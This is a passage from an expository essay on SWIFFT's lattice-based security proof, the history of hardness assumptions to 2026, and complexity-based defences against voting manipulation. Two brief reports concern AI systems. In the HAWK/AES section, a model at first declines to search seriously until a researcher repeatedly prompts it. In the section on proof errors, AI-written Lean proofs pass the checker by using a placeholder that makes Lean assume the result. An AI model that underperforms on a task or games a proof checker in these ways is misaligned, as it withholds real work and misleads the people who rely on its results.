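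The attack works because SWIFFT's output is a plain sum. This additive design makes the function fast and the proof possible, but it lowers security by about 150 bits from the 256 bits (2^256 operations) of an ideal 512-bit hash function.

Lattice algorithms can also search for collisions, but they work on a different lattice from the ones in the proof. The lists of integers that SWIFFT's table sends to zero form a 1,024-dimensional lattice, and a collision is one of its shortest nonzero vectors, measured by largest coordinate. In 2008 the designers considered 1,024 dimensions too many for the lattice algorithms then available. This explains how SWIFFT can resist attack even though the 64-dimensional problem is easy.

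Buchmann and Lindner (2008), in *Secure Parameters for SWIFFT*, studied pseudo-collisions, a weaker goal than real collisions that the designers had also discussed. The difference between two colliding inputs contains only −1s, 0s and 1s, so its ordinary length is at most √1024 = 32. A pseudo-collision is any nonzero solution within this length limit, even if some entries are 2 or larger. Two strings of bits cannot differ by 2 in any position, so most pseudo-collisions do not give real collisions, but the designers thought they might be a useful starting point for finding real ones.

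In experiments, Buchmann and Lindner found that producing pseudo-collisions is about as hard as breaking a cipher with a 68-bit key. That is low enough that a thousand machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would try every key in under four days. They recommended conservative parameters that match a 127-bit cipher instead. They also removed the requirement that n be a power of 2, which had forced designers to jump from 64 straight to 128. Their method allows many sizes in between, such as 66, 70 and 72.

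| Task | Estimated cost | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest vector in a 64-dimensional lattice, as in the proof | About 2^19 operations | Rule of thumb from Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Pseudo-collision in SWIFFT | Like a 68-bit cipher | Buchmann and Lindner |
| Pseudo-collision with the conservative parameters | Like a 127-bit cipher | Buchmann and Lindner |
| Collision in SWIFFT | At least 2^106 operations | Lyubashevsky and colleagues |
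| Inversion of SWIFFT | About 2^128 operations | Lyubashevsky and colleagues |

### SWIFFTX and the SHA-3 competition

In October 2008 SWIFFT's designers and two colleagues entered a strengthened version in NIST's competition for a new standard hash function, SHA-3. *SWIFFTX* (Arbitman, Dogon and colleagues, 2008) describes this version, which combines four copies of SWIFFT. Three copies with different coefficients process the same 2,048-bit input. A fixed substitution table then scrambles their outputs, which destroys the linearity, and the fourth copy compresses the result to 520 bits.

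The proof still applies to SWIFFTX because the scrambling step never sends two inputs to the same output, so any collision in SWIFFTX contains a collision in at least one of the four copies. Arbitman and colleagues also estimated how many operations attacks on the separate layers would take. Finding collisions in the first layer would take about 2^384 operations, more than the 2^256 needed for a brute-force collision search on the full 512-bit hash. Inverting the last layer would take only about 2^100, but the attacker would then have to invert the first layer, which would take about 2^512. They concluded that no such attack beats brute force.

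The proof supports much less than 2^256, because it guarantees only that SWIFFTX is as strong as its weakest copy of SWIFFT. An attacker can find collisions in the last copy in at most the 2^106 operations needed for basic SWIFFT, since setting the extra input blocks to zero gives the smaller function. Any security above that level depends on the designers' "belief" that the combined function is highly non-linear, for which they offer no reduction.

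NIST admitted SWIFFTX to the first round but left it out of the fourteen candidates kept in July 2009. In 2012 NIST chose Keccak, whose security does not reduce to any named mathematical problem. SWIFFTX was also not especially fast. On a desktop computer, it processed about 6 megabytes a second in plain C and 37 with the processor's parallel instructions.

### What a loose reduction is worth

A reduction is tight if it takes little more computation than the attack it starts from, and loose if it takes far more. If a reduction has to call the collision finder 2^30 times and the lattice problem takes 2^128 operations to solve, the proof guarantees only that finding a collision takes at least 2^98 operations.

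SWIFFT's reduction can easily lose that kind of factor. Suppose the collision finder succeeds on one function in a thousand, and one collision in four leads to a useful vector, the minimum rate in Peikert and Rosen's version. If the reduction starts with a vector a billion times too long, it needs about 30 successful halvings, which take about 120,000 calls to the collision finder, or about 2^17. A factor of this size doesn't affect an asymptotic theorem.

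Some proofs are much tighter. *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026) concerns a digital signature scheme that does not use lattices. It bounds the chance of forging a signature by e (about 2.72) times the chance of solving a particular problem, plus the chance of solving the standard discrete logarithm problem, plus a term that is negligible at normal sizes. With a 255-bit group and a billion signatures, this last term is about 1 in 2^192.

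Even so, the tight proof relies on an assumption that becomes stronger as people use the scheme, and the small loss factor does not reflect this. The named problem has a size parameter that grows by more than nine for every signature the attacker sees, and a larger parameter gives the attacker more information.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued, in a series of papers that began with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004, that many published reductions lose large factors and that designers then pick parameters as if the loss did not exist. SWIFFT does badly by this standard because its proof guarantees nothing at n = 64, even before counting any loss in the reduction. Its designers, however, did not rely on the proof to justify the parameters.

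Lyubashevsky and colleagues value the proof because it rules out structural weaknesses like the one in LASH. Besides the collision between the all-zero and all-one inputs, LASH has a collision between the alternating patterns 0101…01 and 1010…10 for about one in 256 choices of the coefficients. This holds at both input lengths LASH's designers proposed, 640 and 1,024 bits.

LASH is good evidence for this view. An attack of that sort on SWIFFT would work at every size, including sizes where the theorem applies, so the proof makes such attacks unlikely even at n = 64. The known attacks are therefore more representative of the possible ones. But the proof gives no assurance against attacks that work only because n or p is small.

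Such size-dependent failures do occur. *The problem with the SURF scheme* (2017) reports that an assumption in the signature scheme's security proof was easy to break for exactly the parameters the scheme needed, so the proof no longer gave confidence in the scheme. Wang, Esgin and colleagues (2026) describe a practical attack on a lattice assumption that other researchers introduced only in 2025. The attack needs small secrets, a small ring dimension and an attacker who can choose part of the problem. SWIFFT's ring is also small, but the attack does not apply because SWIFFT's coefficients are random and it has no secret.

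### One function for everyone

The theorem concerns a randomly drawn function, but in practice a standard fixes one function, and everybody uses it for years. An attacker can spend those years on that one function and may find a weakness that most others in the family don't have. SWIFFT's designers suggest deriving the coefficients from public numbers, such as the digits of π, to guard against a backdoor in them.

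SWIFFTX does this, taking its 6,144 coefficients from the digits of π and its substitution table from the digits of e. For the coefficients, Arbitman and colleagues read the decimals of π three at a time, discard any number from 771 upwards, and reduce the rest modulo 257. Because 771 is three times 257, all 257 values are equally likely if the digits are random. The process uses about 24,000 digits of π.

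A designer who has to use a public recipe still has some freedom, because π, e and √2 all look equally innocent. The more common weak functions are, the more a dishonest designer can exploit that freedom. For any two inputs fixed in advance, the chance that a random SWIFFT function makes them collide is below 1 in 2^328, and the chance that at least one of a million recipes does so is below 1 in 2^308. In LASH, by contrast, one draw in 256 was weak, so a designer who tried a few hundred recipes could expect to find a weak one that raised no suspicion.

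Other weaknesses might be more common in SWIFFT than a collision between two chosen inputs. The theorem limits them in principle, but it gives no figure for how common they are at n = 64. Using π also requires the assumption that its digits give a typical member of the family, which is very plausible but not part of the theorem.

### Errors in the proofs

The analysis so far assumes that the proof is correct. SWIFFT's theorem rests on two independent papers, which is reassuring, but published security proofs are sometimes wrong. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) calls handwritten proofs "notoriously error-prone" in the most common style of cryptographic argument, which goes from the real system to an ideal one through a chain of small changes.

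A well-known case is OCB2, an encryption mode designed to also protect messages against tampering. It had a security proof from 2004 and became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge a message after obtaining the encryption of just one chosen message. The cipher inside OCB2 was sound, but the proof that built on it contained a mistake that had gone unnoticed for fourteen years.

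A lattice example followed in August 2026. Pradhan and colleagues had argued that breaking their scheme for computing on encrypted data was at least as hard as Ring-LWE, a standard problem in which small random errors hide a secret in a system of equations. *Key Recovery from Residue-Confined Errors in the Pradhan CRT-RLWE Construction* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) showed that the argument fails. For some error distributions that the scheme's conditions allow, anyone can usually compute the secret key from the public key in a single step.

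The mistake was in the reduction, which has to turn Ring-LWE instances into instances of the new problem with the right error distribution, but produces the wrong one. For one standard choice of errors, the intended and actual distributions of a single coefficient are 3/8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. At the scheme's actual dimension, the distance between the full distributions is almost exactly 1. The mistake does not affect the hardness of Ring-LWE itself.

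Olejnik, in *AI grinding*, reports that this failure surfaced on the first day of work with AI tools, in the same month that the scheme appeared in a journal. Olejnik also describes two failures of other kinds:

- A voting protocol was meant to let voters show a convincing fake receipt to anyone who tried to coerce them. The fake receipts differed statistically from real ones at every permitted parameter setting, so a coercer could tell them apart.
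- A commitment scheme accepted a degenerate value that made its check trivially true. The owner of a commitment could then open it to any message.

None of this affected the hardness assumptions, which was also true of the eight failures in Olejnik and Naskrecki's wider collection. A hardness assumption can withstand decades of scrutiny while only one or two people have carefully checked the step that connects it to the product.

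Computer-checked proofs are the obvious remedy, and they now cover results close to SWIFFT's. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) derives pseudorandomness from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. The proof checker Lean has verified four of its theorems, nine lemmas and three corollaries, including the worst-case lattice reduction. Such a check would probably have caught the faulty step in the Pradhan scheme, because it would have required a proof that two distributions match.

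Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects evidence that proofs often pass Lean's check even though the statement doesn't mean what was intended. One audit rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Another found hundreds of defects in collections of formal problems, including statements that are true only because nothing can satisfy their conditions.

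A machine-checked version of SWIFFT's theorem would not cover n = 64 and p = 257, because those parameters do not meet the theorem's conditions.

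## How the hardness assumptions held up from 1996 to 2026

SWIFFT's security proof rests on one unproven assumption, that no feasible algorithm finds short vectors in every ideal lattice of a certain family. Nobody knows how to prove a statement like this. The evidence for it is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and so far failed to find one. Anyone who needs a thirty-year guarantee therefore has to ask how long such assumptions usually last.

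SWIFFT (2008) found no way to exploit the algebraic structure of ideal lattices, so it assumed that short vectors were as hard to find in them as in other lattices. The first results against this assumption came from quantum computing within eight years.

### Quantum algorithms for ideal lattices

A principal ideal consists of all the multiples of one polynomial, its generator. Some early lattice schemes relied on short generators being hard to find. As Fernandez recounts in *Beyond LWE* (2026), a series of quantum and classical algorithms published from 2014 onwards broke those schemes. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev completed the attack in 2016, and Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski extended the approach to all ideals in 2017. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time on a quantum computer and finds a vector at most roughly 2^√n times as long as the shortest, ignoring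 smaller terms in the exponent.

The algorithm works for cyclotomic rings, including SWIFFT's, but its approximation factor is much too large to affect SWIFFT's proof. With n = 16,384 and m = 64, the proof assumes that short vectors are hard to find within a factor of about 10^10. The quantum algorithm reaches about 10^38. The classical LLL algorithm, which ignores the structure, guarantees only about 10^2466. So the structure of ideal lattices helped a quantum attacker enormously, but not enough to contradict the assumption.

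Alice Pellet-Mary, Guillaume Hanrot and Damien Stehlé later found trade-offs that use a long preliminary computation. This computation depends only on the ring, so an attacker could do it once and reuse it for every ideal lattice over that ring.

### Three claims that failed

Researchers also announced several quantum breakthroughs that did not hold up. In 2021 Lior Eldar and Sean Hallgren described an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem on certain lattices. Ducas and Wessel van Woerden then pointed out that LLL already solved the same instances on an ordinary computer.

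A much more alarming claim came on 10 April 2024, when Chen (2024) announced in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that approximates short-vector problems to within a factor of about n^4.5 in all lattices, including unstructured ones. The algorithm would not quite have broken the main lattice systems, as Aaronson explained in *That IACR preprint*, but a modestly better approximation factor would have been enough. The same was true of SWIFFT's proof, whose factor grows only slightly faster than n. Eight days later Chen withdrew the main claim because of an error in the algorithm's ninth step, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently. Another researcher proposed a repair in 2025, but it depends on extra assumptions, and a rebuttal followed within weeks.

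The third claim came in August 2026 from Daniel Simon, whose 1994 work inspired Shor's factoring algorithm. If correct, it would have given a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding short lattice vectors within an approximation factor close to √n, smaller than the factor in SWIFFT's proof. Within days, critics posted a counterexample to one of its lemmas. On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry published a proof that the method cannot work as described. The proof's main bound was checked in Lean. Simon responded in October and has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that the response does not remove the problem.

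These episodes show that experts can quickly settle a claim about a central assumption, at least when it attracts this much attention. They add little evidence that the assumptions are true, because when one method fails, every other method remains untested. Fernandez makes this point about Simon's claim.

### An AI system weakens HAWK

In July 2026 an AI system found a serious weakness in HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme that was then a candidate in a NIST competition. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, the problem of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Experts had missed the weakness in two rounds of review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised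 it was not a specialist in lattice cryptography.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations a second, that takes less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack because the method still takes exponential time, but they would need keys about twice as long to regain their intended security. Short keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's team has since withdrawn it from the competition. The attack does not apply to other lattice schemes.

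The same model also made the best attack on a shortened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs 2^105 chosen messages, so it has no practical effect. How the model found the attack is more relevant to the history of assumptions. At first the model did not search seriously and wrote that "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new.

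A problem's reputation can also discourage human researchers from working on it, in which case twenty years without an attack may include far fewer than twenty years of serious search. AI systems change this by making a serious search easy to start. Checking the results takes longer. The model spent about a week on the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

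### A refuted hypothesis in complexity theory

In October a much older assumption failed in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. SWIFFT does not depend on that assumption, but the failure shows that long-standing assumptions can be wrong.

On 26 October OpenAI announced the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of short conditions. The hypothesis says that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic take

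2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps instead. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. Ignoring the constant hidden by the O, it is still 97% of n for a million variables and 66% of n for 2^100 variables.

Because of its constants, the version that attains this bound runs an exhaustive search on formulas with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Szeider puts this threshold even higher for the simpler algorithm in the main part of OpenAI's paper, at 2^(10^10) variables.

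Hundreds of published results had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that other problems have no fast algorithms. Brunner and colleagues recover many of these results, with slightly smaller exponents, from an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are slower than that. For example, theorists can no longer rule out every algorithm for 3SAT on planar networks whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, but they can still rule out exponents of n^0.49.

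Theorists preferred the 1999 hypothesis because it gave sharper results. Similarly, SWIFFT's designers accepted a stronger assumption than Ajtai's in return for speed. In both cases, the weaker assumption has held up better.

### Slightly faster classical attacks on lattice problems

Classical attacks on lattice problems improved in 2026 too. Most of the new results concern learning with errors (LWE) or its structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. In LWE, small errors hide a secret in a system of equations. Most lattice encryption depends on LWE, which is closely related to SIS.

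In September, Hu (2026) presented *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, joint work with Xuyuan Han and Yiming Gao on unstructured LWE. For some parameter ranges, their algorithm takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That is less than exponential, but ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,024 to only 5.4 at n = 10^100.

The same researchers then extended the method to structured lattices in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026), which covers scaled-up versions of all seven lattice schemes that reached the third round of NIST's main competition. They used OpenAI models to explore ideas and draft proofs, then checked the results themselves. They did not find that any scheme is easier to break at its specified size.

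These attacks exploit the narrow range of the secrets and errors, which designers keep small for efficiency. Avoiding algebraic structure does not prevent them, since one of the seven schemes, FrodoKEM, uses unstructured lattices. Regev's 2005 worst-case proof for LWE requires errors of at least about √n, and practical schemes use much smaller ones. Like SWIFFT with its modulus of 257, these schemes have parameters outside the range of the theorem that motivated their design.

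Another line of attack starts from OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives that, if OpenAI's theorem holds, some forms of Ring-LWE with very small errors have slightly subexponential classical attacks. ChatGPT wrote the derivation under Nigel Smart's direction. The derivation inherits the theorem's enormous thresholds, so the attack would not beat existing ones at any realistic size.

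Only one of the classical results concerns the task of an attack on SWIFFT, finding collisions for binary inputs. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (Czyżewska, Drabik and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for the unstructured version of this task that works for every table of numbers. Its advantage over exhaustive search increases with the ratio of input length to output length, but the improvement is asymptotic only if this ratio grows without limit. In SWIFFT the ratio is fixed at about 2, and the modulus is prime, whereas the algorithm is for a power-of-two modulus.

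### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for module lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published the year's most important result for SWIFFT, a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company found the algorithm with unreleased Claude models. These rings also underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the encryption and signature standards that NIST published in 2024.

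CIRG gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the degree of the ring, k is the rank of the lattice and poly(k) is some fixed power of k. For any fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the work of an exponential attack that takes 2^n steps by 2^1024, but multiplies the work of an attack that takes n^(log n) steps by only 2^21, or about two million. Increasing n therefore adds much less quantum security than designers previously believed.

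The formula does not give the number of operations an attack needs at actual sizes. For n = 256, the degree that ML-KEM uses, n^(log n) is only 2^64, but CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-KEM. The large difference comes from the rank and from constants that the formula omits. The older attacks need fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical.

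Scott Aaronson and CIRG agree that nobody can use the attack today, but they draw different conclusions. Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and that large constants often shrink as researchers improve an algorithm. When NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, Aaronson had asked why it did not accept larger keys in exchange for a less risky problem, and never heard a fully convincing answer. After the paper appeared, Aaronson added a qualification, quoted by Tsai, that the resources the attack needs also grow exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth.

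CIRG also expects improvements in the near future, but treats their effect on real systems as an open question. Ryan points out that the standards use rings of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, while the advantage appears only at extremely large degrees. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing rapid advances in AI and quantum computing. CIRG also recommends continuing the move, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

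Anthropic released three companion papers that support the security of other lattice systems. CIRG reports that these papers strengthen the theoretical basis of cryptography from unstructured lattices. It also counts Anthropic's failure to find a better quantum attack on those lattices as meaningful evidence for their security. The strength of such evidence depends on how thorough the search was, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. These records would let cryptographers judge an assumption by how hard people have tried to refute it as well as by its age.

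Mathematical proofs of hardness also exist for some structured lattices. *SVP Is NP-Hard for Some Rank-2 Cyclotomic Modules* (Liu, Feng and Pan, 2026) proves that the exact shortest vector problem is NP-hard for some module lattices of rank 2. An efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve a huge class of problems that most experts consider intractable. However, the paper's rings differ from SWIFFT's, and cryptographic proofs depend on approximate versions of the problem, which can be much easier.

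### What remains of SWIFFT's guarantee

SWIFFT uses a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, and the ideal lattices in its proof have rank 1, the lowest possible. These lattices belong to the family for which Anthropic's algorithm is fastest. But CIRG's assessment does not discuss SWIFFT, and a limited search found no other source that applies the result to it.

The consequences depend on which problem the algorithm solves. SWIFFT's proof assumes that it is hard to find a nonzero lattice vector within a factor of 72mn log² n of the shortest. CIRG describes the algorithm's targets as "certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE", and gives no approximation factor. If the algorithm achieves SWIFFT's factor, the lattice problem is much easier for quantum computers than researchers thought in 2008. If it achieves only larger factors, it does not yet directly weaken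 SWIFFT's assumption, but it does give less reason to trust it.

The reduction is valid whether or not a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm solves the lattice problem, because it shows only how to turn collisions into short vectors. Even the assumption might still be true as literally stated, since it excludes only polynomial-time algorithms and quasi-polynomial time is slightly longer. But if such an algorithm exists, the proof no longer supports the claim that quantum attacks on SWIFFT take exponential time.

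None of this produces a collision, because the reduction does not work in reverse. Fernandez similarly writes that for signatures that depend on SIS, solving the underlying problem removes a premise of the security argument but "does not by itself yield a forgery". An attacker would still need a way to find collisions in SWIFFT itself, and nobody has published one that uses the new result.

SWIFFT's security proof gave a reason to think that the design had no structural flaw like the one in LASH, since a fast attack that worked at every size would also have been a breakthrough in lattice algorithms. This argument is now weaker for quantum attacks, because part of that breakthrough may already have happened. It is almost unchanged for classical attacks, because Anthropic found no improvement there and the other new attacks are only slightly subexponential. The proof never guaranteed that breaking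 SWIFFT at its actual size would take any particular number of operations, so there is no such figure to revise.

### How long assumptions have lasted

If someone had based a thirty-year guarantee on SWIFFT's assumption in 2008, serious doubts about the assumption's quantum security would have arisen in the eighteenth year. The table compares this with other assumptions and schemes, including three unrelated to short vectors: McEliece, which depends on error-correcting codes; Rainbow, on systems of quadratic equations; and SIKE, on maps between elliptic curves.

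| Assumption or scheme | Introduced | Status in December 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEliece encryption | 1978 | Better classical attacks since 2024 | Germany's cybersecurity agency advises against new deployments |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 1990 | Standing | None |
| Hardness of short vectors in unstructured lattices | 1996 | Standing | None |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | Refuted in October 2026 | None at any size a computer can store |
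| Rainbow signatures | 2005 | Broken in 2022 | Key recovery in 53 hours on a laptop |
| Hardness of short vectors in SWIFFT's ideal lattices | 2006 | In doubt for quantum attackers since November 2026 | None so far |
| SIKE encryption | 2011 | Broken in 2022 | Complete break in about an hour on a laptop |
| HAWK signatures | 2022 | Weakened in July 2026 | Withdrawn before deployment |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They show that an assumption's age is an imperfect guide to its security. McEliece had resisted attack for more than forty years, but Fernandez reports that the lowest new estimates for recovering a McEliece key range from 2^89 to 2^128 operations, depending on the parameters and on how one accounts for memory. The estimates rely on heuristics that researchers have tested only on small keys.

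One crude way to forecast how long an assumption will last is to assume that the present is a random moment in its lifetime. On that basis, the chance of surviving another thirty years is 50% for an assumption that has already survived thirty, and 12% for one that has survived four. These figures are probably too optimistic now, because they ignore how much harder people and machines are searching for flaws. AI systems found the results on HAWK, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and module lattices within about four months.

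The amount of warning also varies. Nine years before Anthropic's result, the 2017 algorithm for ideal lattices showed that structure could help quantum attackers. SIKE was still under consideration in the fourth round of NIST's competition when a classical attack broke it completely.

Public papers may also give less warning than they used to. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Until the details are public, nobody outside the agencies and companies can tell which assumptions the discoveries concern.

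### How cryptographers prepare for failures

Larger safety margins are the simplest precaution that CIRG recommends, and they work well against gradual improvements in attacks. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, higher security levels increase the rank and leave n at 256, and the computation needed for Anthropic's attack grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The lattices in SWIFFT's proof always have rank 1, so a designer can make the lattice problem harder only by increasing n, which is less effective against this attack.

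A designer could instead give up the algebraic structure, as Aaronson suggested for encryption. At SWIFFT's size, an unstructured function would need 65,536 random numbers rather than 1,024 and could no longer use the fast Fourier transform.

No security margin would have saved SIKE, because its assumption failed completely. Hybrid encryption systems are designed for such failures. They combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so an attacker must break both to read a message. Many systems that now use ML-KEM pair it with an older scheme. The usual way to combine two hash functions, such as SWIFFT and SHA-256, is to concatenate their outputs, so that two inputs collide only if they collide under both functions.

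If two assumptions each had a 10% chance of failing within thirty years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. Independence is doubtful, because the same AI systems can search for attacks on every scheme at once. Fernandez also warns that combining different assumptions guarantees security only if the combination has its own security argument. Hybrids also need a supply of alternative schemes. In 2025 NIST selected HQC, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, and CIRG urges NIST to standardise more designs, even if they are less efficient.

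The third precaution is to make schemes easy to replace. This takes planning, since whole industries have to change software at the same time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in October, lists the standards that quantum computers threaten and the ones that should replace them. NIST approved the report 40 days before Anthropic published its attack on the problems underlying two of the replacements. However, Ryan thinks a mistake during a rushed change of keys is currently a greater risk to users than the new attack.

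Replacing an encryption scheme also protects only later uses. If someone records an encrypted message in 2026, that copy is protected only by the original scheme, whatever the sender adopts later.

All three precautions allow for the possibility that hardness assumptions fail. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, asks whether cryptography could rely on something more permanent. Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, however advanced the AI that runs it. The best known is the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program, and no future discovery can change that.

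Zhang presents this as a research agenda, not a solution. The impossibility results are worst-case statements, while cryptography needs average-case hardness. For lattices, Ajtai's theorem derives average-case hardness from worst-case hardness, but nobody has a comparable theorem for the halting problem. Cryptography also needs finite instances with secret solutions that legitimate users can check quickly, so an attacker with unlimited time could always find a solution by trying every possibility. Zhang's example encryption scheme uses systems of quadratic equations, and its security depends on the unproven assumption that random systems of this kind are hard to solve.

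## Hardness as a safeguard in voting, CAPTCHAs and finance

Zhang's proposal and a much older one for protecting elections both lack a step from worst-case to average-case hardness. Three researchers made the older proposal in 1989, suggesting that dishonest voting does little harm if nobody can feasibly work out how to do it. In 2003 a second group proposed a similar defence for keeping automated programs out of websites. In 2010 a third group showed that a hard problem could also protect a dishonest seller of financial products. The table lists the five parts of a guarantee for each case.

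| Part | Voting | CAPTCHAs | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined failure | A voter finds a false ballot that elects a chosen candidate. | A program passes a test meant for people. | A buyer notices that the seller rigged the products. |
| Class of attackers | Voters with feasible computing power who know all the other ballots | Programs, but not people paid to solve tests | Buyers with feasible computing power |
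| Distribution of instances | None | Random tests from the website's generator | Products assembled at random, with or without a hidden cluster |
| Reduction | A method that always finds such ballots would solve every logic puzzle of a certain type. | A program that passes would solve a named AI problem. | A buyer who notices the rigging would find hidden clusters in random networks. |
| Hardness assumption | No efficient algorithm solves all of these puzzles. | AI researchers agree that the problem is beyond current programs. | No efficient algorithm finds such clusters. |

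### Strategic voting

Voters can sometimes get a better result by ranking the candidates falsely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this can happen under every voting rule with at least three possible winners, unless a single voter decides every outcome.

Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, illustrate this with an imaginary country that votes on three options, B, L and U. Each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, a rule called the Borda count. The voters' true rankings are as follows:

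| Number of voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | L | B | U |
| 98 | B | L | U |
| 7 | U | B | L |

If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 307 points, against 306 for L and 14 for U. If two of L's supporters move B to last place, B falls to 305 and L wins. But B's supporters can do the same to L. If all the supporters of L and B put their main rival last, U wins with 216 points, against 208 for L and 203 for B, even though these supporters, 202 of the 209 voters, like U least.

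In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) accepted that voters can sometimes gain by casting false ballots and asked how hard such ballots are to find. They wanted voting rules to be "easy to use but hard to abuse".

Many common rules fail this test, because a simple procedure finds a suitable ballot whenever one exists. The voter puts their favourite first, then fills each remaining place with any candidate who can take it without overtaking the favourite. For example, suppose a supporter of L knows that the other 208 ballots give B 306 points and L 304. Putting L first raises L to 306. Putting B second would raise B to 307, so the voter puts U second instead, and L ties for first place.

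The procedure fails for a rule that chess federations use to break ties. A candidate's main score is the number of head-to-head contests won. If several candidates tie, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving a candidate up your ballot can therefore help a rival who has beaten them, so you can't fill the ballot one place at a time.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a useful false ballot under this rule is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but checking a proposed ballot is easy.

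The reduction turns a logic puzzle into an election. Each condition in the puzzle becomes a rival who trails the voter's favourite by three points in the tie-break. The rival catches up only if three specific opponents all win contests that are still undecided. Each undecided contest stands for one true-or-false variable in the puzzle, and the voter's ballot decides the result. The favourite wins outright only if the voter's choices satisfy every condition.

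The resulting elections look nothing like real ones. A puzzle with 99 variables and 132 conditions becomes an election with 4,292 candidates.

### Why typical elections remain easy to manipulate

This hardness is only worst-case. If NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, as most experts believe, every efficient method of cheating fails on some elections, but those elections may never take place. Worst-case hardness alone does not protect a given election, because a voter who wants to cheat has to solve only that one. Bartholdi and colleagues compared their problem with cryptography and wrote that they would have preferred a rule that was dependably hard to abuse. They thought that proving a rule had this property was beyond the complexity theory of the time.

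Most real elections have few candidates. With three, a voter can try all six rankings. Even the 104 supporters of L, acting together, have only about 117 million combinations of ballots, which a laptop can check.

Manipulations can often be computed in larger elections too. Instant-runoff voting, also called the single transferable vote, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places in each round until one remains, and it is also NP-hard to manipulate. But Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe an algorithm whose running time grows only as 1.62^m for m candidates. For 20 candidates that factor is about 15,000, while the number of possible rankings is about 2.4 × 10^18. In Walsh's experiments the algorithm often found false ballots quickly, even with hundreds of candidates.

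The Borda count shows that a hardness proof may offer little protection in practice. Coordinating false ballots between two voters is an NP-hard problem. Yet a simple method that builds the ballots one at a time needs at most one more coordinating voter than the minimum that could succeed.

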